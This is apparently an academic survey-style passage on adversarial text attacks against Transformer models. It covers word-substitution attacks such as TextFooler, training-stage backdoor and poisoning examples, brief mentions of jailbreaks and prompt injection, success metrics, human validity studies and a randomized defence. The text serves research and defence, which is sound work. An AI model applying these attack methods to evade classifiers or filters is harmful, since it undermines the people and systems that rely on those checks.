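# Adversarial text attacks on Transformer language models, in training and at inference

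## What an adversarial text is and when it is used

An adversarial text is an input that someone has altered, or written from scratch, to make a language model err or produce an output the attacker chose. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduces a software library of such attacks, gives an example. A sentiment classifier, a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, labels the film review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" changes the label to negative with 100% confidence, though no human reader would take the new sentence for a complaint.

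The idea came from image recognition, where researchers showed in 2013 that a small, well-chosen change to a picture could fool a classifier. For example, adding noise too faint to see can make a classifier label a picture of a pig as an airliner. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* (NLP is natural language processing) points out that text has no exact counterpart, because two texts that nobody can tell apart are the same text.
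Substituting look-alike letters from another alphabet comes close, but most attacks on text make visible changes, so researchers have had to decide which changes count as small. They also distinguish attacks by timing, since an attacker can 
alter the input to a finished model or plant altered examples in the data on which a model will train, which is called poisoning.

### From characters to a prediction

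Nearly all current language models are Transformers, neural networks built around an operation called attention. Hugging Face's tutorial *Behind the pipeline* shows how DistilBERT, a compact relative of the model BERT, processes the sentence "I hate this so much!" First, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the units of the model's fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number. The five words and the exclamation mark become one token each, and the tokenizer adds a marker at either end, so the sentence becomes 101, 1045, 5223, 2023, 2061, 2172, 999, 102. The model receives only these numbers, not the letters, so even a one-letter misspelling of "hate" would replace 5223 with one or more different numbers.

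Tokens need not be whole words. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) explains that a vocabulary of single characters makes sequences very long, while a vocabulary of words has to be huge and still has no entry for a new word. The usual compromise is to keep common words whole and build rarer ones from pieces. In Hugging Face's *Tokenizers*, for example, the tokenizer for a version of BERT splits "Transformer" into "transform" and "er". The splits depend on frequency in the text used to build the tokenizer's vocabulary, and they can look arbitrary. In an example from *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), the number 804 is split into two tokens.

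The model then looks up a vector for each token, its embedding. For token x_t at position t, the starting vector is

e_t = W_e[:, x_t] + W_p[:, t]

where W_e holds one column of learned numbers per vocabulary entry and W_p one column per position. In DistilBERT each vector has 768 numbers. The lookup is what makes text awkward to attack. Someone attacking an image can nudge a pixel by a hair, but a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has 30,000 columns and nothing in between, so a change to the text always means a jump from one column to another.

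Attention mixes these vectors. The model computes a query q from the current token's vector, and a key k_t and a value v_t from the vector of each token t in the context. The weight on token t is exp(q·k_t/√d) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the context tokens, where d is the dimension of q. The output is the weighted sum of the values. After several layers, each token's vector depends on its neighbours, so swapping one token can change the vectors throughout the sentence. A final layer, the head, turns the output into one score per label. "I hate this so much!" gets 4.1692 for negative and −3.3464 for positive. The softmax function (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) converts these to 0.9995 and 0.0005. To change the label to positive, an attacker has to make the positive score higher than the negative one.

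BERT is an encoder whose attention runs in both directions, so each token's vector can draw on the words before and after it. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) put a special classification token at the front of every input and feed its final vector to the head. The same design handles entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, because the two sentences go in as a single sequence.

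In a generative model, such as those in the GPT series, each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) fully specifies this decoder-only design, in which the head acts on the last token's vector. The head assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The model then picks one, appends it and repeats, so its output can be any text, whereas a sentiment classifier has only two possible outputs.

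### The formal definition, and where it stops fitting

For classifiers the standard definition is short. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, take a model F that maps a text to a label, and a function Sim that scores the similarity of two texts between 0 and 1. An altered text x′ is an adversarial example for the original x if

F(x′) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε

where ε is a threshold that the attacker or the experimenter sets. The formula compares two outputs of the model, and the true label appears nowhere in it. It therefore rests on two assumptions: that the model classified x correctly to begin with, and that a sufficiently similar text deserves the same label. Experimenters secure the first by attacking only inputs that the model gets right. The second is harder.

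What counts as similar depends on the attack. Some attacks aim for visual similarity, with a few changed characters or a plausible typo, while others aim to preserve meaning. Jin and colleagues take the second approach and require more than the formula does: people should still assign the original label, find the meaning unchanged and judge the text fluent. Their method computes Sim automatically with a second neural network, which turns each text into a vector and compares the two vectors by the angle between them. That network can also be wrong, so an altered review can pass the threshold even though its meaning has changed, in which case the model's changed prediction is not an error. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, conclude that automatic similarity scores fall short of human judgement and recommend human evaluation.

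With generative models the first condition goes wrong as well. Ask a chatbot the same question in two wordings and the answers will probably differ, so F(x′) ≠ F(x) holds for countless pairs that nobody would call an attack. The attacker usually wants a particular output, or any output of a particular kind. Roth and colleagues use a translation system as their example. Given "Save me it's over 100°F", it translates correctly into German. Given "Save me it's over 102°F", it produces "Rette mich, es ist über 22°C", and the attack has succeeded because its aim was to get "22°C" into the translation. For a target text y made of tokens y_1 to y_n, the attacker can look for an input x′ that makes this product large:

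P(y | x′) = P(y_1 | x′) · P(y_2 | x′, y_1) · … · P(y_n | x′, y_1, …, y_{n−1})

There is no similarity term here, and often none is needed, because a person who types the whole prompt has no original text to stay close to. This is true of a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to comply with a harmful request that its safety training taught it to refuse. Resemblance matters again when the text must go unnoticed, as in a prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will process for a user. Even then, the text doesn't have to mean the same as some earlier text.

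### When an attacker can act

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life cycle into four stages and orders attacks by the access they require.

In pre-training, the model learns from a large body of general text. BERT trained on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, and learned by predicting tokens that its developers had hidden. A generative model learns by predicting the next token. An attacker at this stage can alter the training text, because anyone can edit Wikipedia, and the web-scale collections behind newer models include pages that anyone can publish.

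Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a task with a much smaller set of examples, such as reviews with labels or instructions with good answers. An attacker can tamper with those examples and labels, or with the model file. Fine-tuning takes little computing time. Starting from the pre-trained model, Devlin and colleagues could reproduce every result in their paper within an hour on one specialised processor. Many developers therefore start with a model that somebody else trained, and inherit whatever that person put into it.

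Most chat models then go through preference training. People compare answers, and the developers adjust the model towards the answers people prefer, often using a reward model, a second network that learns to predict the ratings. An attacker can tamper with either the ratings or the reward model. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (Li and Fung, 2025) cites an attack called BadGPT that compromises the reward model.

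At inference, when the finished model is in use, its weights stay fixed and the attacker manipulates its input. That input can be the user's prompt, or documents, search results and database entries that the surrounding software fetches. An attacker can also exploit settings offered to programmers. Verma and colleagues single out one that lets a caller raise or lower the odds of chosen tokens, which an attacker can use to work out the model's probabilities.

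Verma and colleagues expect training-time attacks to come mainly from insiders or state agencies, because these attacks require access to the training data and the model's internals. This seems right for a private fine-tuning set but less convincing for pre-training text from the open web, where an attacker needs only a page that the developer's crawler will collect.

Access also varies within a stage. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how the model's error would respond to a small change in each number of the input. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and some models' outputs reveal more than others. Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the predicted label and the model's confidence in it, while a chat service may return only text. An attacker without the weights can still build an attack on a freely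 available model and try it on the closed one, and an attack that also works on the closed model is said to transfer.

The table sorts attacks by stage. Token-level attacks change, insert or delete single characters, parts of words, words or tokens. Sentence-level attacks add a sentence or rewrite the text. The "Spotless" example comes from Morris and colleagues, and the other examples are invented for illustration.

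| Stage | Token-level attack | Sentence-level attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Web pages in which a nonsense word always precedes the same harmless phrase | Web pages in which one fixed sentence always precedes that phrase |
| Fine-tuning | Negative reviews that contain a rare string of letters and carry the label "positive" | Negative reviews that contain "I saw it on a Sunday with my brother" and carry the label "positive" |
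| Preference training | Prompts with a nonsense word, where the top rating goes to any answer that mentions bananas | Prompts in the style of a formal letter, where the top rating goes to the same answers |
| Inference, classifier | "Spotless" in place of "Perfect" in a review | A paraphrase of the review that keeps the meaning and flips the label |
| Inference, generative model | A token sequence, found by search, that makes the model print a chosen harmless word | A sentence in a web page that tells the model to end its summary with that word |

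The three training rows describe backdoors, which are behaviours that a model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Researchers also use "trigger" in the term "universal trigger", which means a token sequence that an attacker finds after training and that misleads an unmodified model on many different inputs. The two are easy to confuse, and Li and Fung cite the same work by Wallace and colleagues under both headings, once for rare tokens in fine-tuning data and once for rare tokens in prompts. They can be told apart by testing the trigger on a clean copy of the model, where a universal trigger still works but a backdoor trigger has no effect.

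### Four components of a token-level attack

Dozens of published attacks alter text token by token, and many differ in only one respect. Roth and colleagues therefore classify the components of attacks rather than whole attacks. They take their four components from Morris and colleagues.

The goal function determines whether an attack has succeeded and usually how close it has come. In an untargeted attack on a classifier, any wrong label counts as success, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a particular wrong label. With only two labels, these are the same. Roth and colleagues found no standard goal for attacks on models that output text. Some attackers try to make a translation as bad as possible by some metric. Others try to change every word of it or to insert a chosen word, as in the "22°C" example.

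Transformations are the edits an attacker can make to a text, such as replacing, inserting, deleting or reordering tokens. Replacement is by far the most common, and most of the design effort goes into choosing the candidate replacements. Allowing any token works best against the model but ruins the text. A thesaurus offers real synonyms but ignores which sense of a word is meant. Attackers can also choose words with nearby embeddings, but these include opposites such as "fast" and "slow", which occur in similar contexts. Many attackers therefore use embeddings that other researchers have adjusted to push such pairs apart. A second language model can propose words that suit the context, but this takes more computation.

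Constraints exclude candidates that spoil the text. An attacker might limit the number of changed words, require each replacement to be the same part of speech, leave words like "the" unchanged, or set a minimum similarity score. Looser constraints raise the success rate but produce worse examples, so a success rate is hard to interpret on its own. For one attack based on a genetic algorithm, the original paper reported 97.0% success against a classifier of film reviews. Morris and colleagues ran their own version on the same dataset with a stricter fluency check and got 73.0%, while the share of words changed fell from 14.7% to 4.0%. They had expected the stricter check to lower the success rate, though they also attacked a separately trained model and used only 100 reviews.

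The search method decides which edits to try and in what order. Trying every combination is impractical. If each word in a 20-word review can be kept or replaced with one of 50 candidates, there are 51^20 possible versions, more than 10^34. A common shortcut deletes each word in turn to measure how much the model's confidence depends on it, then replaces words in order of importance, keeping the best candidate each time. This takes at most 20 + 20 × 50 = 1,020 trials. A white-box attacker can rank the words with a single forward and backward pass through the model. Other methods work on several partly altered texts at once, or combine the most successful ones to make new texts.

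Breaking attacks down this way shows how much they share. In Morris and colleagues' catalogue of 16 attacks, DeepWordBug and TextBugger make the same kinds of character edits and search in the same way. The main difference is that DeepWordBug limits the number of edits, while TextBugger requires the edited text to have a similar meaning. TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, uses the same synonym swaps and search as an attack that tries to make a text-generating model produce an output with no words in common with its original output.

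### Measuring success

Suppose an experimenter tests a classifier on 100 inputs. It classifies 90 correctly, and an attack flips 72 of those. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach their goal: 72 out of 90, or 80%. The 10 inputs that the model already had wrong do not count, since there was nothing to attack. The after-attack accuracy is the share of all inputs that the model still gets right, 18 out of 100, or 18%. The two are linked:

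after-attack accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

In this example, after-attack accuracy is 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. Either after-attack accuracy or success rate can mislead when reported alone. A worse classifier that gets 60 of 100 inputs right and loses 42 of them also ends at 18%, but the attack succeeded on only 70% of attempts. In a real run from the TextAttack documentation, an older type of network classified 157 of 200 film reviews correctly and DeepWordBug flipped 128 of those, for a success rate of 81.5% and an after-attack accuracy of 14.5%.

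Along with the success rate, experimenters usually report the share of words changed (15.5% on average in that run), the similarity between the original and altered text, and the number of times the attacker queried the model (32.7 on average). The number of queries matters most in black-box attacks, where a service may charge for each query or notice many near-identical requests.

Other types of attack need different measures. With a generative model there may be no correct label, so after-attack accuracy has no meaning, and the success rate is the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted. A computer can check for an exact string, but deciding whether an answer complies with a request takes judgement, and a lenient judge produces a higher rate. For a backdoor, researchers report the share of inputs with the trigger that get the attacker's label. They also report accuracy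 on clean inputs, because a drop there could alert the model's owner. For transfer, they measure the success rate on a model other than the one they used to build the attack. Testing a defence requires an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence, because an attack designed for the undefended model may fail where a better-informed attacker would succeed.

After-attack accuracy depends on both the model and the attack. Morris and colleagues trained a small sentiment classifier, which scored 77.30% on unaltered text, and ran several attacks on it. Its accuracy fell to 2.23% under TextFooler, 23.46% under DeepWordBug, and only 64.57% under HotFlip. HotFlip did the least damage even though it is the only white-box attack of the three and uses the model's gradients. This is probably because the library's version may change no more than two words, and may replace them only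 with close synonyms that are the same part of speech.

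## Replacing words using only the model's outputs

Jin and colleagues' TextFooler, which did far more damage than DeepWordBug or HotFlip in the comparison above, is a black-box attack. It uses only the classifier's labels and confidences. It also relies on word vectors, a part-of-speech tagger, and a network that compares sentences, all of which the attacker can download.

### TextFooler step by step

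TextFooler first ranks the words by the deletion shortcut described earlier. Let X∖w be the text X without the word w, Y the correct label, and F_Y(X) the classifier's confidence in it. If the label is still Y after the deletion, the word's importance is the confidence that the deletion cost:

I_w = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion changes the label from Y to Z, the confidence that Z gained counts as well:

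I_w = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

With only two labels, the confidences add up to 1, so the two bracketed terms are equal and a word whose removal changes the label gets twice the score that one term would give.

TextFooler then drops stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them would break the grammar, and takes the remaining words in order of importance. For each one it does the following:

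1. It collects up to 50 candidate replacements, the word's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) in embeddings adjusted to keep opposites apart. Candidates with a similarity below 0.7 drop out.
2. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and compares the result with the text before the swap, using a network called the Universal Sentence Encoder. Candidates below a set similarity drop out.
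4. It queries the classifier with each version that is left. If any of them changes the label, TextFooler keeps the one most similar to the original text and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the confidence in Y the most and moves on to the next word.

The search is greedy, meaning TextFooler never goes back to a word it has replaced. If it runs out of words before the label changes, the attack fails.

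Take the review "A tedious film with a clumsy script", and suppose that the classifier is 96% confident that it is negative. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Deleting the content words one at a time gives these scores:

| Deleted word | Confidence in "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| tedious | 0.48 | (0.96 − 0.48) + (0.52 − 0.04) = 0.96 |
| clumsy | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| script | 0.93 | 0.03 |
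| film | 0.95 | 0.01 |

TextFooler starts with "tedious". Suppose the candidates are "boring", "monotonous", "laborious" and "tedium". TextFooler discards "tedium" because it is a noun. The classifier's confidence in "negative" is 0.97 with "boring", 0.90 with "monotonous" and 0.71 with "laborious". None of these changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "laborious", which lowers the confidence most, and moves on to "clumsy". The confidence is now 0.62 with "awkward", 0.41 with "ungainly" and 0.35 with "gauche". Both "ungainly" and "gauche" change the label to "positive". If the sentence encoder rates the version with "ungainly" closer to the original, TextFooler picks "ungainly", even though "gauche" lowers the confidence more.

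The result is "A laborious film with a ungainly script", which the classifier now labels positive with 59% confidence. The attack took 14 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions (stop words included) and six for the candidates. The new sentence has a grammatical error because the procedure doesn't change "a" to "an". Its meaning has also shifted slightly, since "laborious" doesn't mean quite the same thing as "tedious".

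### Results on BERT

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 test examples from each of several datasets. On MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews that average 20 words, it reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed 16.7% of the words, about three per review, and used 166 queries for each. On IMDB, where reviews average 215 words, it reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%. It changed 6.1% of the words, about 13 per review, and used 1,134 queries for each. The attack succeeded on 87% of the MR reviews and 85% of the IMDB reviews that BERT had originally classified correctly.

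BERT did even worse on entailment. Its accuracy on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs based on image captions, fell from 89.4% to 4.0%. It did slightly better at detecting fake news, where accuracy fell from 97.8% to 19.3%. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the detector call a real article fake, but much harder to make it call a fake one real, which is presumably what an attacker would want.

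The importance ranking accounts for much of the attack's effect. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of each text but chose the words at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of the MR reviews correctly. The sentence check weakens the attack only slightly. Removing it lowered after-attack accuracy on MR from 11.5% to 6.2%, but also allowed replacements such as "diction" for "expressive".

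Synonyms can fool a model pretrained on billions of words partly because the attack replaces common words that indicate the correct label with words that are rare in the fine-tuning data. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, counted how often the words swapped by TextFooler occurred in that data. In AG News, a dataset of news stories sorted into four topics, the median removed word occurred 736 times and the median replacement 18 times. In Yelp reviews, the medians were 4,240 and 19. In the news data, 67% of the removed words had their highest relative frequency in stories on the correct topic, compared with 25% of the replacements, which is what chance would give with four topics.

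### Other candidates, other searches

PWWS, the attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019), takes synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English. It also swaps names. For example, it replaces a place name with the most common place name that never occurs in texts sharing the input's correct label. This changes the facts in a news story, though perhaps not its topic.

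PWWS differs from TextFooler in its ordering too. An important word may have no damaging synonym, in which case visiting it early wastes a change. PWWS therefore finds the best substitute for every word before it replaces anything, and scores word i as

H_i = softmax(S)_i · ΔP_i

where S_i is the confidence lost when an "unknown" token takes the word's place, and ΔP_i is the confidence lost with the best substitute. Ren and colleagues compared this with an ordering by S_i alone. Against a convolutional network on IMDB, ordering by S_i left 9.64% accuracy and changed 14.38% of the words, while PWWS left 5.50% and changed only 3.81%. The attack was much weaker on other tasks, leaving a similar network with 56.72% accuracy on news topics. Ren and colleagues attacked no Transformers, but Hauser and colleagues later ran PWWS on BERT and it succeeded on 92.23% of Yelp reviews and 64.95% of news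 stories.

The main weakness of taking replacements from a dictionary is that two words can be synonyms in one sense but not in another. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, replacing "funny" with "laughable" in "this movie was funny as hell" changes the classifier's prediction from a confident positive to a negative. WordNet lists the two words as synonyms, but someone who calls a comedy laughable usually means it as a criticism.

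A year earlier, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, had used a genetic algorithm, which develops many altered texts at once. To alter a text, the attack picks a random word, finds its eight nearest neighbours among adjusted word vectors, uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the surrounding words, and inserts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label. It first alters 60 copies of the original this way. If none gets the wrong label, it carries the best one over unchanged to the next generation. To make each of the other texts in that generation, it draws two existing texts, favouring those closest to success, takes each word at random from one or the other, and alters one more word. It stops if it hasn't succeeded after 20 generations.

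The 97% success rate mentioned earlier came from running this attack against a recurrent network on IMDB. Applying the same operation greedily to a single text succeeded only 52% of the time and changed more words. Combining texts helps because two partly successful versions may have useful changes in different places.

Masked language models such as BERT, which are trained to predict hidden tokens, can also supply replacement candidates. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) masks the target word, takes BERT's top 50 predictions, and filters them by part of speech and sentence similarity. It can also insert a new word next to an existing one. On MR, replacement alone lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy from 85.28% to 44.05%, insertion alone lowered it to 32.05%, and doing both at the same position lowered it to 19.21%. Accuracy under TextFooler was 30.74% in their runs, but Jin and colleagues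 had reported 11.5%, so results for the same attack can vary considerably between papers.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the original word visible when BERT predicts replacements, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would be just as good a guess. This also saves computation, since a single pass through BERT yields candidates for every position. For a rare word that the tokenizer splits into pieces, the attack combines predictions for the pieces and keeps the combinations to which BERT assigns the highest probability. It does not filter candidates by part of speech.

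Li and colleagues compared three of these attacks on BERT, using TextFooler's published results on IMDB:

| Attack | IMDB: accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries | Yelp: accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | – | – | 95.6% | – | – |
| Genetic | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 | 31.0% | 10.1% | 6,137 |
| TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 |
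| BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |

These three attacks differ in their rules about which replacements they may use, as well as in how they search for them. The genetic attack looks like the worst of the three here, although Li and colleagues ran it on only 50 of the IMDB reviews because it is so slow (2,582 seconds per review, against 42 for TextFooler and 16 for BERT-Attack). *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) compared the genetic search with TextFooler's greedy search under the same rules. On MR, under TextFooler's rules, the genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time and the greedy search 91.1%, but the genetic search needed 3,226 queries per review against 77. TextFooler had beaten the genetic attack's published figures because its rules were looser.

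### Is the meaning preserved?

Looser rules for replacing words matter because an attack is valid only if the altered text still deserves its original label. Jin and colleagues checked this with two judges per task and 100 altered texts from each of two datasets. The judges' labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI. On a similarity scale where 0 means dissimilar, 0.5 ambiguous and 1 similar, the altered texts averaged 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. The MR examples came from an attack on an older recurrent network, so only the SNLI figures apply to BERT.

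Alzantot and colleagues reported similar results for their own attack. They had 20 volunteers label 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. The volunteers also rated the difference between the original and altered versions from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), giving an average of 2.23. That is close to the scale's midpoint of 2.5, although Alzantot and colleagues call the difference small.

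Morris and colleagues objected to asking judges whether two sentences are similar, because people may say yes when the sentences share most of their words, even if the one difference reverses the meaning. They instead showed judges the original and altered text and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). In one TextFooler example, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" becomes "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". In half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original. Some were mistakes people rarely make, such as "i can't compares".

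Hauser and colleagues tested whether individual word swaps preserve meaning. They took 100 swaps from each of four attacks on BERT and showed crowdworkers the original and altered fragments in an 11-word window, with the changed word highlighted. The crowdworkers rated whether the meaning was preserved on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). TextFooler scored highest, with an average of 3.47, and only 24% of its swaps averaged above 5 ("somewhat agree").

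Most successful attacks need several swaps. If each has a 24% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others, two are both acceptable 0.24² = 5.8% of the time, and three 0.24³ = 1.4% of the time. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if all its swaps are acceptable, and estimate the share of valid attacks as

P(valid) ≈ Σ_i p(i) · p^i

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words and p is the chance that a single swap is acceptable. Suppose that 10% of attacks change one word, 10% change two, 10% change three and the rest change more. The sum is then 0.10 × 0.24 + 0.10 × 0.058 + 0.10 × 0.014, or 3.1%, and the longer attacks add at most another 0.2%. With the actual counts, Hauser and colleagues get about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. This is the basis for their claim that 96 to 99%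 of successful attacks are invalid.

The exact figure is uncertain. With 100 swaps per attack, 24% has a margin of error of about eight points. The independence assumption is also doubtful, as Hauser and colleagues acknowledge. They think it makes their estimate too high, because readers who see several changes at once are probably harder to satisfy. But the estimate could also be too low, because some texts are full of words with good synonyms and others have hardly any, so acceptable swaps may cluster in the same texts. Even if they clustered perfectly, the valid share would be only about 24%. The exact percentage matters less than the failure of roughly three-quarters of TextFooler's individual swaps.

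### Why the ratings disagree

The same attack scored 0.91 out of 1 with one group of judges, 3.28 out of 5 with another and 3.47 out of 7 with a third. The wording of the question explains some of the difference. In Hauser and colleagues' first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence. They apparently thought they were judging whether both words fit the same context, so the experimenters had to add a note with an example.

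The way the texts are displayed also affects the ratings. Someone who compares two 200-word reviews that differ in a few places will probably call them similar without looking for the differences. Highlighting the change prevents this but may also lower ratings, since an 11-word window hides the rest of the review and focuses attention on one odd word. PWWS's swaps averaged 3.83 when workers saw only the pair of words, about the same as TextFooler's 3.88, but 2.70 when workers saw the surrounding text, which revealed that the synonyms from WordNet were often for the wrong sense of the original word.

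The studies also differed in whether they tested if a text kept its meaning or its label. A text can lose some of its meaning and keep its label, because a reviewer's verdict can be obvious even when several words are slightly off. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested on a larger scale whether texts kept their labels. They ran nine word-level attacks on DistilBERT sentiment classifiers and surveyed 378 people, each of whom saw a random mix of original and altered texts. The table compares their results with those of Hauser and colleagues.

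| Attack | Success on BERT, Yelp | Success on BERT, AG News | Swaps rated as keeping the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Altered reviews given the original label by people (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 90.5% | 85.0% | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 92.2% | 65.0% | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 93.5% | 79.4% | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 31.5% | 14.3% | 3% | 55.4% |
| Unaltered text | – | – | – | 88.8% |

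People labelled the reviews TextFooler altered almost as accurately as the unaltered ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. So TextFooler usually damages a review's meaning without changing its verdict, and BERT is usually wrong when it changes its answer. People labelled the reviews BAE altered barely better than chance. Across all nine attacks, participants disagreed with the original label 28.14% of the time. This figure overstates the damage, because they also disagreed with the label on 11.22% of the unaltered texts.

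BAE's poor results are surprising, since Garg and Ramakrishnan had found its output more natural than TextFooler's. But a replacement can sound natural and still change the meaning. Their paper gives the example of "the food was good", where BERT may well suggest "bad" in place of "good". They rely on the sentence encoder to catch such cases, but it often misses them. Hauser and colleagues ran BAE with a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.936, far above BERT-Attack's 0.2, and it still got the worst ratings of the four attacks. The high threshold probably explains its low success rate. BERT-Attack removes known opposites when it attacks sentiment classifiers, but Li and colleagues concede that opposites and irrelevant words still get through.

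Replacing a word changes an entailment label more easily than a sentiment label. Jin and colleagues give the example of the premise "a kid with red hat is running", which entails "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running". When Li and colleagues asked people to label BERT-Attack's output, accuracy fell from 91% to 85% on film reviews and from 90% to 70% on entailment pairs.

Jin and colleagues' transfer results fit the same pattern. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the altered IMDB reviews that had fooled a convolutional network, close to its accuracy on unaltered reviews. It correctly classified only 67.7% of the altered SNLI pairs that had fooled an older entailment model. One explanation is that the changes made many of the SNLI labels wrong but left the review labels correct. Weaknesses shared by the models could also explain some of the SNLI errors.

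*Elephant in the Room* (2020) also reports that most attacks fool their target classifiers but often produce unnatural language and change the text's correct label. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) found that four common ways of generating substitutes all produced a large share of words that were ungrammatical or changed the meaning. The usual automatic checks were poor at catching these words. For this reason, human reviewers filtered the attack outputs for AdvGLUE, a robustness benchmark.

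### What remains under stricter rules

Morris and colleagues rebuilt TextFooler with thresholds they had set by asking people. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 between each word and its replacement and at least 0.98 between the original and altered sentences, and they rejected any swap that introduced an error their grammar checker detected. Ratings for preserved meaning rose to about 4. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR and from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB. The word threshold caused most of the drop, since removing it alone brought the success rate on IMDB back to 87.1%.

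Some of the surviving examples are convincing. The classifier correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but changing "film" to "films" made it positive. BERT makes mistakes that no reader would make, though far less often than the headline success rates suggest. The true rate is probably somewhat higher than Morris and colleagues' figures, because thresholds this strict also exclude many swaps that people would accept, as Hauser and colleagues point out.

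Hauser and colleagues also found a loophole in TextFooler's sentence check, which compares each new version with the previous one rather than the original (step 3 above). The text can drift far from the original through small changes that each pass the check. When they compared every version with the original instead, leaving the check's threshold unchanged, the attack's success rate fell from 84.99% to 24.95% on AG News and from 90.47% to 49.22% on Yelp. The attack they modified used a word-similarity threshold of 0.5, as Morris and colleagues' did before they tightened it, rather than the 0.7 in Jin and colleagues' paper. The lower threshold may explain some of the worst replacements.

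They then tried to stop the attacks with a two-part defence. During training, they found the most important words in each text and replaced them with random neighbours, mostly distant ones, so that the classifier would see the kind of words that attackers use. At inference, they made eight copies of each incoming text, replaced 40% of the words other than stop words in each copy with random neighbours, and added up the classifier's scores for the copies. Random replacement tends to undo an attack because the attack depends on a precise choice of words.

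Training alone reduced TextFooler's success rate on Yelp from 90.47% to 29.79%. Adding the random copies lowered it to 4.37% on Yelp and 3.93% on AG News, while accuracy on unaltered text fell by less than one percentage point. The success rates of PWWS and BERT-Attack also fell below 5%, but Hauser and colleagues had first restricted both attacks to swaps with a word similarity of at least 0.5. That restriction alone had cut BERT-Attack's success rate on AG News from 79.43% to 20.72%.

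For all these figures, Hauser and colleagues generated the altered texts by attacking the classifier without the random copies, then passed them through the full defence. A real black-box attacker would query the whole defended system and keep searching until a text got through. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They expect the randomness to make such a search difficult, since the answers to the attacker's queries would be noisy, but they did not test this.

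### Does an attacker need to preserve meaning?

Defenders of these attacks can reply that a real attacker doesn't have to preserve meaning exactly. Morris and colleagues allow for this, since they hold that the rules depend on the attacker's purpose. Someone trying to get a copied paper past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar. But people who download a pirated PDF know that someone has altered it to evade detection, and don't care how suspicious it looks as long as the content is intact. By the same reasoning, a spammer loses nothing from an awkward synonym if recipients still click the link, though Hauser and colleagues' rule would count that message as an invalid attack.

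Dyrmishi and colleagues disagree, because spam, phishing and fake news have to get past a filter and then persuade a person, which text that seems garbled by a machine will not do. They cite a fake news story that evades a detector by using invented names such as "Donald Hobo", which would show any reader that the story is fake. In their survey, people identified 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered.

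That figure probably overstates how often an attacker would be caught, because the questionnaire had told participants about computer-altered text and asked them to look for it. Someone skimming an inbox is less alert and is used to bad writing. For security, what matters is whether the altered message still gets people to do what the attacker wants, and a survey about labels, meaning and suspicion measures that only indirectly. The objection about meaning is much stronger when researchers use these attacks to measure how well a model understands language. If an attack replaces "riveting" with "baffling", a classifier that changes its answer to negative may be correct.

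## Changing characters and the division into tokens

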